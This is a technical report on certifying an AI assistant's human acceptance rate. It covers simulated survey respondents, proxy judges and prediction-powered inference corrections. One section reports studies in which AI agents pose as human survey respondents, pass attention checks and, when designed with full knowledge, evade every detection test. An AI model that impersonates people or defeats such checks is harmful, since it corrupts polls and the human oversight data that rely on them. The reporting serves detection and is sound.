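For the running case, the safest design is to have 300 people judge one randomly assigned output each, because this keeps the exact binomial rule. Asking 100 people for six judgments each gives about the same precision, and costs about half as much if recruiting a person costs ten times as much as one extra judgment. But with this design the developer would lose the exact rule and have to know or estimate r. To avoid needing r, it could treat each rater's share of acceptances as a single observation, which still accounts for the clustering by rater. Conformal calibration needs its own methods for judgments grouped by rater.

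### Machine-generated answers in human panels

Language models can now complete online surveys in place of people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), 10 to 52 fake responses, costing five cents each, would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

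Answers written by language models are especially harmful when the human sample is used to correct a proxy. Suppose people would accept 75% of replies and the proxy predicts 85%. If 30% of the supposedly human judgments came from a language model that gives the same judgments as the proxy, the corrected estimate would be 78% instead of 75%. The interval would also be too narrow, because the proxy would appear to agree with people more closely than it does.

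Researchers dispute how often AI chatbots answer online surveys. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. The journal rejected the reply, and one of its authors works for Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a Prolific-funded preprint that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the preprint's detection tool.

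*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates of suspected AI responses. Of 211 people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests the researchers kept. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people looking up or pasting answers, so these are not exact counts of AI agents. MTurk respondents rated the use of AI to complete surveys as more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed. Certifying that a population accepts AI outputs relies on a similar kind of opinion.

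Fake survey respondents can be people as well as bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries filling in surveys for money. Their judgments are as useless as a bot's for a certificate about one country's adults.

Westwood recommends that scientists reconsider relying on opt-in samples that are easy to join. Pew's researchers think polls that recruit offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents, though Enns and Marshall say they know of no study measuring AI fraud in probability samples. For online platforms, Zhang and colleagues advise combining several tests, checking them on verified people so that hard questions don't exclude honest raters, and changing them regularly. Their tests never caught an agent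 whose designer knew them in full, but running that agent cost $6.23 on a survey that paid $1.

The developer should fix its exclusion rules before looking at the judgments. It can allow for fakes that the rules miss by assuming that they all say yes. If it assumes that fakes make up at most 6% of the remaining sample, it can keep the error rate for the 80% claim at 5% by testing against 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.80, or 81.2%. If they could make up 41%, the threshold rises to 88.2%, and the developer would do better to find other raters.

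## How simulated respondents differ from the people they stand for

A developer with sound human judgments can check simulated respondents against them, but the result depends on what the developer compares. The same set of simulated respondents can come fairly close to a population's average answer, yet show only a quarter of its disagreement and predict individuals no better than a table of demographic averages. The evidence comes almost entirely from opinion surveys, which offer large human samples for comparison. None of these studies asked people to judge an assistant's replies, so they show developers which errors to look for but only roughly how large those errors might be.

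### Averages

Simulated respondents do best on averages, especially when the prompt asks for probabilities. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Meta's Llama models on 26 survey questions. Ten came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, every model received about 100 profiles of real respondents. One prompt asked for the person's answer, and the other for the probability of each possible answer.

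The researchers compared the pooled results with the human answer shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. On the American survey, the probability prompt scored between 0.011 and 0.023, and the single-answer prompt between 0.056 and 0.090. On the World Values Survey, the probability prompt scored between 0.037 and 0.046, excluding the smallest model, whose output was mostly unusable. The single-answer prompt scored between 0.23 and 0.38.

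For a certificate, Chen and colleagues are too generous in describing the American scores for the probability prompt as essentially the human distribution. If 80% of people say yes to a question and a model puts the share at 70%, the divergence is about 0.01, slightly better than any score in the benchmark. Yet a 10-point error could change the result for the assistant in the invented table, which clears its threshold by 4.4 points.

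In the Singapore study by Lam and colleagues, GPT-5.4's average answers to 27 World Values Survey questions about immigration and ethics missed the human averages by 0.37 standard deviations when one prompt held all the questions, and by 0.40 when the questions were split into small blocks. If 80% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 0.4, so an error of this size would be about 15 percentage points.

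These errors went in different directions. Almost every simulated Singaporean agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, so their average was 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.24 for real people. The simulated sample was also more tolerant of divorce. It was stricter on benefits fraud, with an average of 1.00 on a ten-point scale of how justifiable it is, compared with 2.51 for real people.

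A survey about music comes closer to the question of acceptance, because it asks for a yes or no to "Do you like to listen to" each of 17 genres. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate the 9,249 respondents of a 2012 American arts survey, 60 times each. The simulated respondents liked more genres than the real respondents did. A sample with this bias would overstate acceptance. But the Singapore results show that the direction of the error depends on the subject, so a developer cannot assume that a simulated sample is too lenient and deduct a few points.

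Language models have a better record at predicting differences between two versions of a text. Cummins describes a study in which Hewitt and co-authors had GPT-4 simulate 70 nationally representative survey experiments containing 476 treatment effects. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as good on average as human forecasters, although the predicted effects were too large. A bias that affects both versions equally cancels out of the difference between them, so a developer could reasonably use a silicon sample to choose which of two wordings to test on people. But a certificate concerns the level of acceptance, and the bias remains in estimates of that level.

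### Spread

Lam and colleagues found a much bigger discrepancy in how much opinions varied. The standard deviation of the simulated samples averaged only 23 to 24% of the human one across the 27 questions, and was smaller on every question. On eight questions, including those on theft, bribery and terrorism, the simulated answers had a standard deviation of zero. The simulated samples came closest on homosexuality, a contested subject in Singapore, with 66 to 70% of the human standard deviation.

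On a yes-or-no question, a simulated sample with too little disagreement must also have the wrong share saying yes, because the standard deviation of the answers, √(p(1 − p)), depends only on that share, p. If 75% of adults would accept a reply but the simulated adults are nearly unanimous, the simulated acceptance rate will be near 100% or near zero.

Simulated respondents differ from people partly because of how chat models produce answers. Silicon sampling treats each call to the model as a random draw from the opinions of people with a given profile. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this assumption on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When they asked it 200 times to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it returned A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to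 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, does not solve the problem. A model scores each possible output and divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. On some tasks the top two options' scores differed by more than 14. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, after division, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the developer's interface allows at most 2.

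The problem grows during instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured it with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the gap between the two yes shares. Across five sampling tasks, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.20 in the original Qwen2.5-7B model to 0.54 in its instruction-tuned version, and from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B. A version of Qwen trained further on code and other non-instruction text scored 0.17, so additional training alone does not explain the increase.

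They then moved to 100 five-point questions from Pew surveys, with 100 profiles per question. In a smaller test, they called the model 50 times for each pairing of a profile and a question, and 57% of the pairings produced the same answer every time. Each profile listed only race, sex, age, education, income and party, so it described a large group of people who disagree with one another. Giving one answer for all of them removes that disagreement, even though a single real person might well repeat an answer 50 times too.

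GPT-4o came closer to Pew's results when asked once for the whole population's answer shares than when it simulated individuals whose answers were added up (a silicon sample). The distance from Pew's results was 0.22 for the single request and 0.46 for the silicon sample. Drawing the simulated individuals' profiles from the actual Pew respondents did not help. Even on the 25 questions where the single request was least accurate, its distance was 0.34, against 0.49 for the silicon sample. On 24 further questions with two to four options, three open models had distances of 0.18 to 0.20 when asked for the shares and 0.25 to 0.36 when simulating individuals.

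A developer who wants only a proxy for average acceptance should therefore ask the model what share of people would accept, but an error of about 0.2 is still far too large to leave uncorrected. For developers who need one answer per simulated person, Jang and colleagues propose randomizing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the profile in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost.

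More information about each person also restores some of the spread. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models five demographic facts about each respondent in a Taiwanese election survey, the respondent's answers to 28 questions, and the population's answer shares for the 14 questions the models had to predict. Two of the models kept about 85% of the human standard deviation and the third kept 67%. A conventional regression that used only the demographic facts kept 38%. Any method that makes one best guess per person from little information normally loses some spread. A developer trying to estimate the population's answer shares would not have them to include in the prompt.

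### Whole respondents

A silicon sample could match the answer shares on every question and still contain respondents unlike any real person. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, introduced the respondent coverage gap to detect this. They treat each respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, with each question counting equally. For every human, the researchers find the distance to the nearest simulated respondent, and then take the 95th percentile of these distances. They divide it by the same figure for the distance from each human to the nearest other human:

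respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human → simulated) / d₉₅(human → other human).

A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample of the same size would. Higher values mean some real people have no close counterpart in the simulated sample. Using the 95th percentile keeps a few very unusual people from determining the result.

The study used the American part of the World Values Survey, with 2,594 respondents, and the 2024 American National Election Studies, with 5,453. It grouped respondents by demographic profile and simulated 100 people per group with each of six models, including the open Qwen3.5-9B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. For comparison, the researchers built artificial respondents from the human data in three ways. The simplest method drew the answer to each question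 independently from the human answer shares. A latent class model sorted people into two types and drew each artificial respondent's answers from the answer shares of one type. A Gaussian copula also reproduced the correlation between answers to each pair of questions.

| Source of the compared respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
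| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Six language models, after correcting their answer shares | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the human answer shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which is surprising because independent draws produce people whose opinions on different questions are unrelated. But the draws had the advantage of using the answer shares of the same people they were scored on. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match those shares too, all six did better than the independent draws, so the models had fallen behind because their answer shares were wrong. The remaining gap between the adjusted models and the copula comes from how each simulated person's answers combine.

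The models failed in two ways. Some, such as Llama-3.3-70B, produced respondents clustered around typical profiles, so unusual people had no counterpart. Others, such as Qwen3.5-9B, produced combinations of answers on the election survey that were unlike those of any human in the sample. Generating more respondents improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 humans, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on a subset of the World Values Survey groups, while independent draws reached 1.00.

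Stronger models narrowed the gap in most cases. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than independent draws, by less than 0.02, but worse than the copula. On the World Values Survey, GPT-5.4 did better than the smaller version of GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the smaller version of Gemini. Both larger models clustered more around typical profiles. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt helped all six original models on both surveys, but none matched the copula. The study did not test fine-tuned models such as those of Suh and colleagues or Krsteski and colleagues, and newer models may do better.

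*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared how opinions on different issues are linked in real people and in 28 language models' answers to 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. A simulated person's view on one issue predicted their other views far better than a real person's did. Much of this extra consistency disappeared once the researchers held the profile's traits fixed, which suggests that the models derived many opinions from the same few demographic facts. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar pattern in Europe, where simulated answers to 15 attitude questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for human answers.

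Simulated opinions are not always too consistent. In Singapore, simulated opinions on ethics were correlated slightly too strongly, but those on immigration were correlated too weakly. Training on survey data may not correct these correlations. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Williams and co-authors in which neither profiles nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

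The copula was also hard to beat in a workplace study. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models complete a 68-item questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. On a combined score for how well the answers preserved the statistical properties of the human data, the best model reached 0.81 and a copula fitted to other employees' answers reached 0.82. The real answers of the employees being simulated scored 0.89. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, so they may be good enough for a pilot study that needs only the direction.

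A difference in how simulated and real respondents' judgments correlate across replies does not affect a claim about average acceptance if each rater judges only one reply. It matters when each person judges several, because a developer who used simulated respondents to estimate the design effect could choose the wrong sample size and misstate the error rate. It would matter even more for a claim that 90% of adults, for example, would accept at least eight of ten replies.

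### Individuals

Predicting a particular person's answer is harder than predicting an average, and demographic profiles are a poor basis for doing it. Chen and colleagues compared their four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. They built the table from respondents outside the test. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model tied with it, and a simple regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the models were 11 to 22 points behind. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the conclusion.

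*Answering the persona, not the person* shows the limits of simulating people from their recorded attributes. The study used 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, which covered 28 countries. The correlation between simulated answers and that participant's own answers was 0.28 for a Gemini model and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Squaring these figures shows that the simulated answers could account for about 7 to 8% of individual variation in a linear prediction.

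The attributes allowed more accurate predictions than the models made. The average answer of people with the same attributes correlated at 0.44 with the individual's answer, which corresponds to 19% of the variation. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with that average. If a model's answers contained no information about a person beyond an imperfect estimate of this average, their correlation with the person's answers would be about 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, close to what the study found. The models therefore seem to have predicted the typical answer for a given profile, and not very precisely. Running the prompt again did not reproduce the differences among people with the same attributes, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among those people.

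Park and co-authors got a much more favourable result when they based each simulated person on a two-hour interview with the real one. According to Ku and colleagues, these agents reached 85% normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey. Normalised accuracy divides the agent's accuracy by the person's consistency. If a person repeats 80% of their answers when asked again, and the agent matches 68% of their original answers, the agent scores 85%.

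This result and the weak European correlations can both be true, partly because the interviews contained far more than a demographic profile. The measures also differ, since guessing a common answer can raise accuracy without raising correlation. If 84.4% of judgments are acceptances, as in the invented table, and people repeat their judgments 90% of the time, a program that always predicts yes would have a normalised accuracy of 84.4/90, or 94%, but would explain none of the differences between judgments. Park's agents may have learned a great deal from the interviews, but their normalised accuracy of 85% does not show how much unless we also know what always guessing the most common answer would have scored.

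The Taiwanese study compares language models with simpler prediction methods. Always choosing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time, and a regression on demographics alone was right 47.0% of the time. The best language model, which also had each person's 28 earlier answers, reached 52.1% without any training on Taiwanese respondents. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% with the same personal information, but needed about 960 respondents' answers to the target questions for training. The language model did worst on a question about Taiwan's future, with a scale from 0 for independence to 10 for unification with China. The three language models averaged 23% on this question, while the random forest reached 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge.

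These results are encouraging mainly for developers who already have rich data about their raters, for example from a panel whose members have answered many surveys. Other developers would have to collect that data, and someone willing to sit through a two-hour interview could spend the time judging the assistant's replies instead. Interviews are therefore worth doing only if the same simulated people will answer many later questions.

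### Subgroups

A model that relies too heavily on demographics should exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues tested this by calculating how much of the variation in answers each demographic trait explained. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but as much as 67% among simulated ones. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% among real people and 60 to 69% in the models.

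The simulations also distorted group averages. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. The model picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of cases on the American survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real education groups differed by under 5 points and simulated ones by 74. Larger models were no less prone to this, and Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku.

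The loss of spread can produce these gaps by itself. Suppose 55% of younger adults and 45% of older adults would accept a reply, and the model always gives each group's majority answer. The 10-point gap becomes 100 points. Always giving the majority answer can also hide a gap. In the invented table, younger adults accept in 88% of their judgments and older adults in 73.6%. If the simulated members of both groups always accepted, the silicon sample would show no difference between the groups, and it would not show that the older group falls below 80%.

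Simulated respondents are less accurate for some groups than for others. Lam and colleagues cite a study by Tan and colleagues in which simulated respondents for Singapore were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. In the music survey, Ma and colleagues found that simulated respondents distorted the links between taste and age, reproduced outdated links with class, and caricatured those with gender and race.

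Some results for subgroups are better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one trait in a profile and kept the rest the same. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the simulated answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. These figures are averages over a long questionnaire about work, and the human sample was too small to detect most minor group differences. On the Pew questions that Jang and colleagues used, an ordinary silicon sample got the direction of the gap between Democrats and Republicans right 64% of the time, and varying the prompts raised this to 76%.

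### Sensitivity to the prompt and the model

Even the format of a prompt affects the answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the American survey, 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8% of Haiku's changed, compared with only 1.1% and 2.6% when they ran an identical prompt twice. On the World Values Survey, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's. Rewriting the list of traits as a sentence changed about 9% of answers on the American survey. If such changes were mostly in the same direction, they could shift an acceptance rate by several points and move a system across its threshold.

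Models can also fail to give usable answers. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities on the World Values Survey, 85% of responses from the smallest Llama model and 40% from Haiku were unusable. A developer who drops such responses without reporting them may be left with an unrepresentative selection of profiles.

No single setup is best for simulating respondents. Cummins simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological questionnaires. He tried 252 setups, which varied in model, randomness or reasoning setting, amount of demographic information, and how the questions were presented. He scored each setup on whether it ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the distribution of their scores, and recovered the correlation between the two questionnaires. Setups that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. A setup that ranks people correctly may therefore be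 a bad choice for estimating an acceptance rate, even on the same questions.

Simulated results can agree across two settings and still be inaccurate. Lam and colleagues' two prompting methods erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions and understated the spread of opinion by nearly the same amount on each question. A developer who reran a silicon sample with the other method would have found stable results that were often wrong. Developers can detect errors shared across settings only by comparing the results with human judgments.

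### What each failure does to a certificate

These failures affect a certificate differently, as the invented table shows. Suppose the simulated respondents always give the majority answer. Most adults would accept each kind of reply in the table, so the simulated acceptance rate is 100% for every kind, while the true average is 84.4%.

An error in the average is the easiest to correct. Apart from sampling error, a representative human sample would show that the silicon sample is 15.6 points too high, and subtracting this difference gives the right average, whatever the error's size or cause. But the correction applies to the mix of people and replies in the human sample and can be wrong for any part of that mix, so a claim about a group needs human judgments from that group. For example, subtracting 15.6 points from the simulated figure for older adults gives 84.4%, when the true figure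 is 73.6%.

Lost spread is a bigger problem for claims about the share of replies that reach a threshold, or about a quantile, such as the acceptance rate that 90% of replies reach. Only the replies about forms, 60% of the total, reach 80% acceptance. But subtracting 15.6 points from every reply's simulated acceptance rate would put them all at 84.4%, so the claim that at least 90% of replies each reach 80% would appear to be true. No single shift can recover differences between replies that the silicon sample did not record. The developer needs either a proxy that separates good replies from bad ones or several human judgments of each sampled reply.

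If a proxy predicts individual judgments poorly, the corrected average is still valid, but the proxy does little to make it more precise. A simulated respondent that always says yes adds no information, so the corrected average is only as precise as the human sample alone. With the best weighting and an unlimited pool of simulated answers, a proxy whose correlation with human judgments was 0.28, as in the better European result, would make 300 human judgments about as precise as 325 without a proxy.

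## Correcting an average acceptance rate with human ratings

A proxy that agrees with people almost all the time can still overestimate the acceptance rate by a few points, so its average error needs to be corrected before it can support a certificate.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Suppose adults would accept 79% of the assistant's replies, one point short of the 80% threshold. A proxy accepts every reply that a person would accept, plus one in ten of those the person would reject. It agrees with people 97.9% of the time. Its Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.93, and by convention anything above 0.80 counts as "almost perfect". But the proxy accepts 81.1% of replies, so if the developer tested 100,000 of its ratings against the threshold, the system would pass nearly every time.

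Arawjo studied the same problem in comparisons between systems, using simulations built to test evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulated conditions did not differ, so a test at the 5% level should have reported a difference 5% of the time. With raw judge scores on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, and they fell to the intended 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no ratings, a higher κ reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at κ = 0.81. Percentage agreement was also an unreliable guide to the risk, since at the same percentage a false positive could be very unlikely or almost certain.

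The likely reason is that agreement rises as a judge's random errors shrink, and those errors had been hiding its bias. As a biased judge becomes less noisy, it stops producing unclear results and starts producing clear but wrong ones.

This also happens with real data. Arawjo had six language models score 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averaged scores agreed with trained human raters at κ = 0.66, which counts as "substantial". The raw model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). Correcting the model scores with the 30 human ratings per topic gave p = 0.31. Over 300 random draws of these ratings, the corrected test reported a difference 5% of the time, which is the expected false-positive rate.

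### The corrected estimate

Let Y be one person's judgment of one reply, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let f be the proxy's rating of the same case. Three averages are needed: Ȳ, the human average in the labelled sample; f̄ₙ, the proxy's average on those same cases; and f̄_N, the proxy's average on the unlabelled pool. The PPI estimate of average acceptance is

f̄_N + (Ȳ − f̄ₙ).

The term in brackets is the proxy's measured error with its sign reversed. If the proxy's long-run average is μ, then f̄_N has expected value μ, and the bracket has expected value average acceptance minus μ. The two μ's cancel, leaving average acceptance, even if the proxy rates replies by their length or at random. People also do not have to agree with one another, because Y is what one randomly drawn adult said about one randomly drawn reply.

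The standard error, as Angelopoulos and colleagues give it, is

√( Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N ).

The second term is nearly zero when the pool is very large. The first is small if the proxy's errors vary little from case to case, so a proxy that scores every case exactly ten points too high would be ideal. If the errors vary widely, the estimate could be less precise than one based on the human judgments alone, even when the proxy is right on average.

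Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, removed that risk, at least in large samples, by adding the tuning weight λ. The same estimate can be written as the human average plus an adjustment, and λ controls how much of the adjustment to apply:

Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ).

With λ = 0 the developer ignores the proxy, and with λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI. Both averages in the bracket estimate μ, so their difference is zero in expectation and the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The variance is Var(Y − λf)/n + λ²Var(f)/N, which is smallest at

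λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)].

With a very large pool, the variance at this weight is (1 − ρ²)·Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between human and proxy ratings. This never exceeds Var(Y)/n, the variance of the human average. λ* is zero if the two ratings are uncorrelated. A negative correlation makes λ* negative, and the proxy still reduces the variance.

The developer has to estimate λ* from the labelled sample, so the corrected rate is only approximately unbiased and the guarantee holds only as the samples grow. Arawjo found that the estimated weight is unstable in small samples, so evalstats adjusts it. The package does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels.

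The same correction is used outside machine learning. A forester might guess the volume of every tree by eye, measure a few, and shift the average guess by the average error. As Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, survey statisticians call the version with λ = 1 the difference estimator, which is closely related to their regression estimators. For a simple average, choosing λ from the data gives a regression estimator with the proxy as the only predictor. PPI extended the idea to any black-box predictor and to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. A developer who wants only average acceptance can therefore use established survey methods, including their treatment of weights. If raters have survey weights, both labelled averages should use them.

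### Two hundred judgments

Suppose 200 randomly drawn adults each judge one randomly drawn reply, and the proxy, fixed beforehand, rates the same cases.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Proxy rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The proxy agrees with people in 172 cases, or 86%, which is only slightly better than the 84% a program would get by always saying yes. On a very large pool, the proxy accepts 91%. A developer who trusted that number would certify the system by a margin of eleven points.

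The human average is 168/200, or 0.840, with a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/200) = 0.0259. The usual lower bound, 1.645 standard errors below the average, is 0.797, so the human ratings alone narrowly fail to support a certificate at 0.80.

Ordinary PPI starts from the proxy's acceptance rate on the pool, 0.91. In the labelled sample the proxy's rate was 0.90 and the human rate was 0.84, so the correction is −0.06 and the estimate is 0.850. The standard error depends on the variance of Y − f, which is −1 in 20 cases, +1 in 8 and 0 in the rest. That variance is 28/200 − 0.06² = 0.1364, slightly more than the 0.1344 of the human judgments, so the proxy has added no precision.

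The best weight, λ, is the covariance between human and proxy acceptance divided by the proxy's variance. The covariance is the share of replies that both accept minus the product of their acceptance rates, or 0.80 − 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.044. The proxy's variance is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so λ is 0.044/0.09, or about 0.49. More intuitively, λ is the difference between the human acceptance rates for replies that the proxy accepted and replies that it rejected. People accepted 160 of the 180 replies that the proxy accepted (88.9%) and 8 of the 20 that it rejected (40%), a difference of about 49 points. Each extra point of proxy acceptance in the pool therefore raises the estimate of human acceptance by about half a point. The proxy's acceptance rate is one point higher in the pool than in the labelled sample, so the estimate rises from 0.840 to 0.845.

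| Estimate | λ | Average acceptance | Standard error | Approximate 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments only | 0 | 0.840 | 0.0259 | 0.797 |
| Ordinary PPI | 1 | 0.850 | 0.0261 | 0.807 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.49 | 0.845 | 0.0238 | 0.806 |

(The *PPI++* formula estimates the proxy's variance from the pool as well as the labelled sample. This gives λ ≈ 0.54 and the same lower bound to three decimals.)

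Both corrected lower bounds are above 0.80, but ordinary PPI's is only because the proxy's acceptance rate happened to be a point higher in the pool than in the labelled sample. If the proxy had accepted 90% of the pool, all three estimates would have been 0.840, but only the tuned estimate would have passed, with a lower bound of 0.801 against 0.797 for the other two. At 89%, none would have passed. The extra precision comes entirely from tuning and is modest here, equivalent to having about 238 human judgments instead of 200. Ordinary PPI also has the highest bound in this example, by a small margin, so the developer might be tempted to report that one. It has to choose the method before seeing the results, for the same reason that it has to choose the claim beforehand.

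The same pattern appeared when Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated predictions that equalled the true value plus random noise. With little noise, tuned PPI behaved like ordinary PPI, and with a lot of noise it behaved like the human average. When the noise was as variable as the true values, tuned PPI clearly beat both. In that case λ* is also about one half.

### When the correction fails

The argument for unbiasedness depends on the proxy having the same expected average on the labelled cases as on the pool. Developers can easily break this condition without noticing.

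**Training on the labelled cases.** Suppose the developer fine-tunes the proxy on the 200 judgments until it reproduces them exactly. The measured error and its variance are then both zero. If the retrained proxy accepts 88% of the pool, the PPI estimate is 88% with almost no uncertainty, even though the developer hasn't tested the proxy on any case it had not seen. Milder versions of this mistake are more common. Arawjo counts it as a violation even to read the disagreements and reword the judge's prompt.

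One remedy is to split the human judgments, using some to build the proxy and the rest to correct it. This can make the estimate less precise than using no proxy at all. If the developer in the running case used 100 of its 300 judgments to build the proxy and got the table above from the other 200, the tuned standard error would be 0.0238. With the same acceptance rate, all 300 judgments without a proxy would have given 0.0212.

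Cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, avoids the waste. The developer divides the labelled sample into K equal parts, for instance ten parts of 20 judgments. It trains ten proxies, each on the 180 judgments outside one part, and measures each proxy's error only on the 20 judgments it never saw. If f⁽ʲ⁾ is the proxy trained without part j, the estimate is

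(average of all K proxies' ratings on the pool) − (1/n) Σⱼ Σ_(i in part j) [f⁽ʲ⁾(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ].

Each proxy is trained without the judgments in its own part, so its expected average there is the same as on the pool, and the two cancel as before. Every judgment helps train nine proxies and correct the tenth. Zrnic and Candès tested the method on estimates of Amazon deforestation, using satellite images and between 319 and 957 field-checked labels. Its intervals were narrower than those from splitting the data and varied less between random divisions of the data.

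The same method works for choosing among prompts if the whole choice is automatic. The program would pick the best of 66 prompts on 180 judgments, test that prompt on the remaining 20, and repeat this ten times. A developer who has reworded the prompt after reading all 200 judgments needs fresh ones, because any 20 held out for testing may already have influenced the wording.

**Choosing which cases people judge.** If human acceptance is d points higher on the labelled cases than on all cases, and proxy acceptance is e points higher, the estimate is too high by d − λe points. In the earlier invented table, people accept the three kinds of reply at rates of 93%, 75% and 68%, averaging 84.4%. Suppose the proxy accepts 96%, 85% and 80% of them, averaging 90.6%. If a developer sends people only the easy replies about forms, d = 8.6 and e = 5.4, so ordinary PPI (λ = 1) is 3.2 points too high and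 PPI with λ = 0.49 is 6.0 points too high. The tuned version does worse because its λ is chosen to minimise variance in a random sample, not to correct the bias of a non-random one.

The safest procedure is to generate the pool first, then use a random number generator to pick the cases that people will judge. The developer may sample rare replies more heavily, as long as it records each case's chance of selection and weights each rating by the inverse of that chance.

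**Inventing the pool.** A simulated respondent rates a reply on behalf of a profile, so the pool consists of pairs of replies and profiles. The labelled sample contains the real raters' profiles. If a language model made up the profiles in the pool, the proxy's average there may settle on a different number, and the estimate acquires a bias of

λ × (proxy's average on invented profiles − proxy's average on real profiles).

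Suppose the simulated people are a little younger and more enthusiastic about technology than real people, and the proxy predicts that they would accept 94% of replies and that real people would accept 90%. At λ = 0.49, the corrected estimate is about two points too high. With a standard error of about 2.6 points, a system exactly at the threshold would be certified roughly 19% of the time instead of 5%.

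The developer can compare the proxy's average on the labelled sample with its average on the pool, and a large gap is a warning. But with 200 labelled cases, the average on the labelled sample has a standard error of about two points, so the developer would miss a four-point gap about half the time. It is better to take the profiles from people drawn in the same way as the raters, such as members of the same panel who were not asked to judge a reply.

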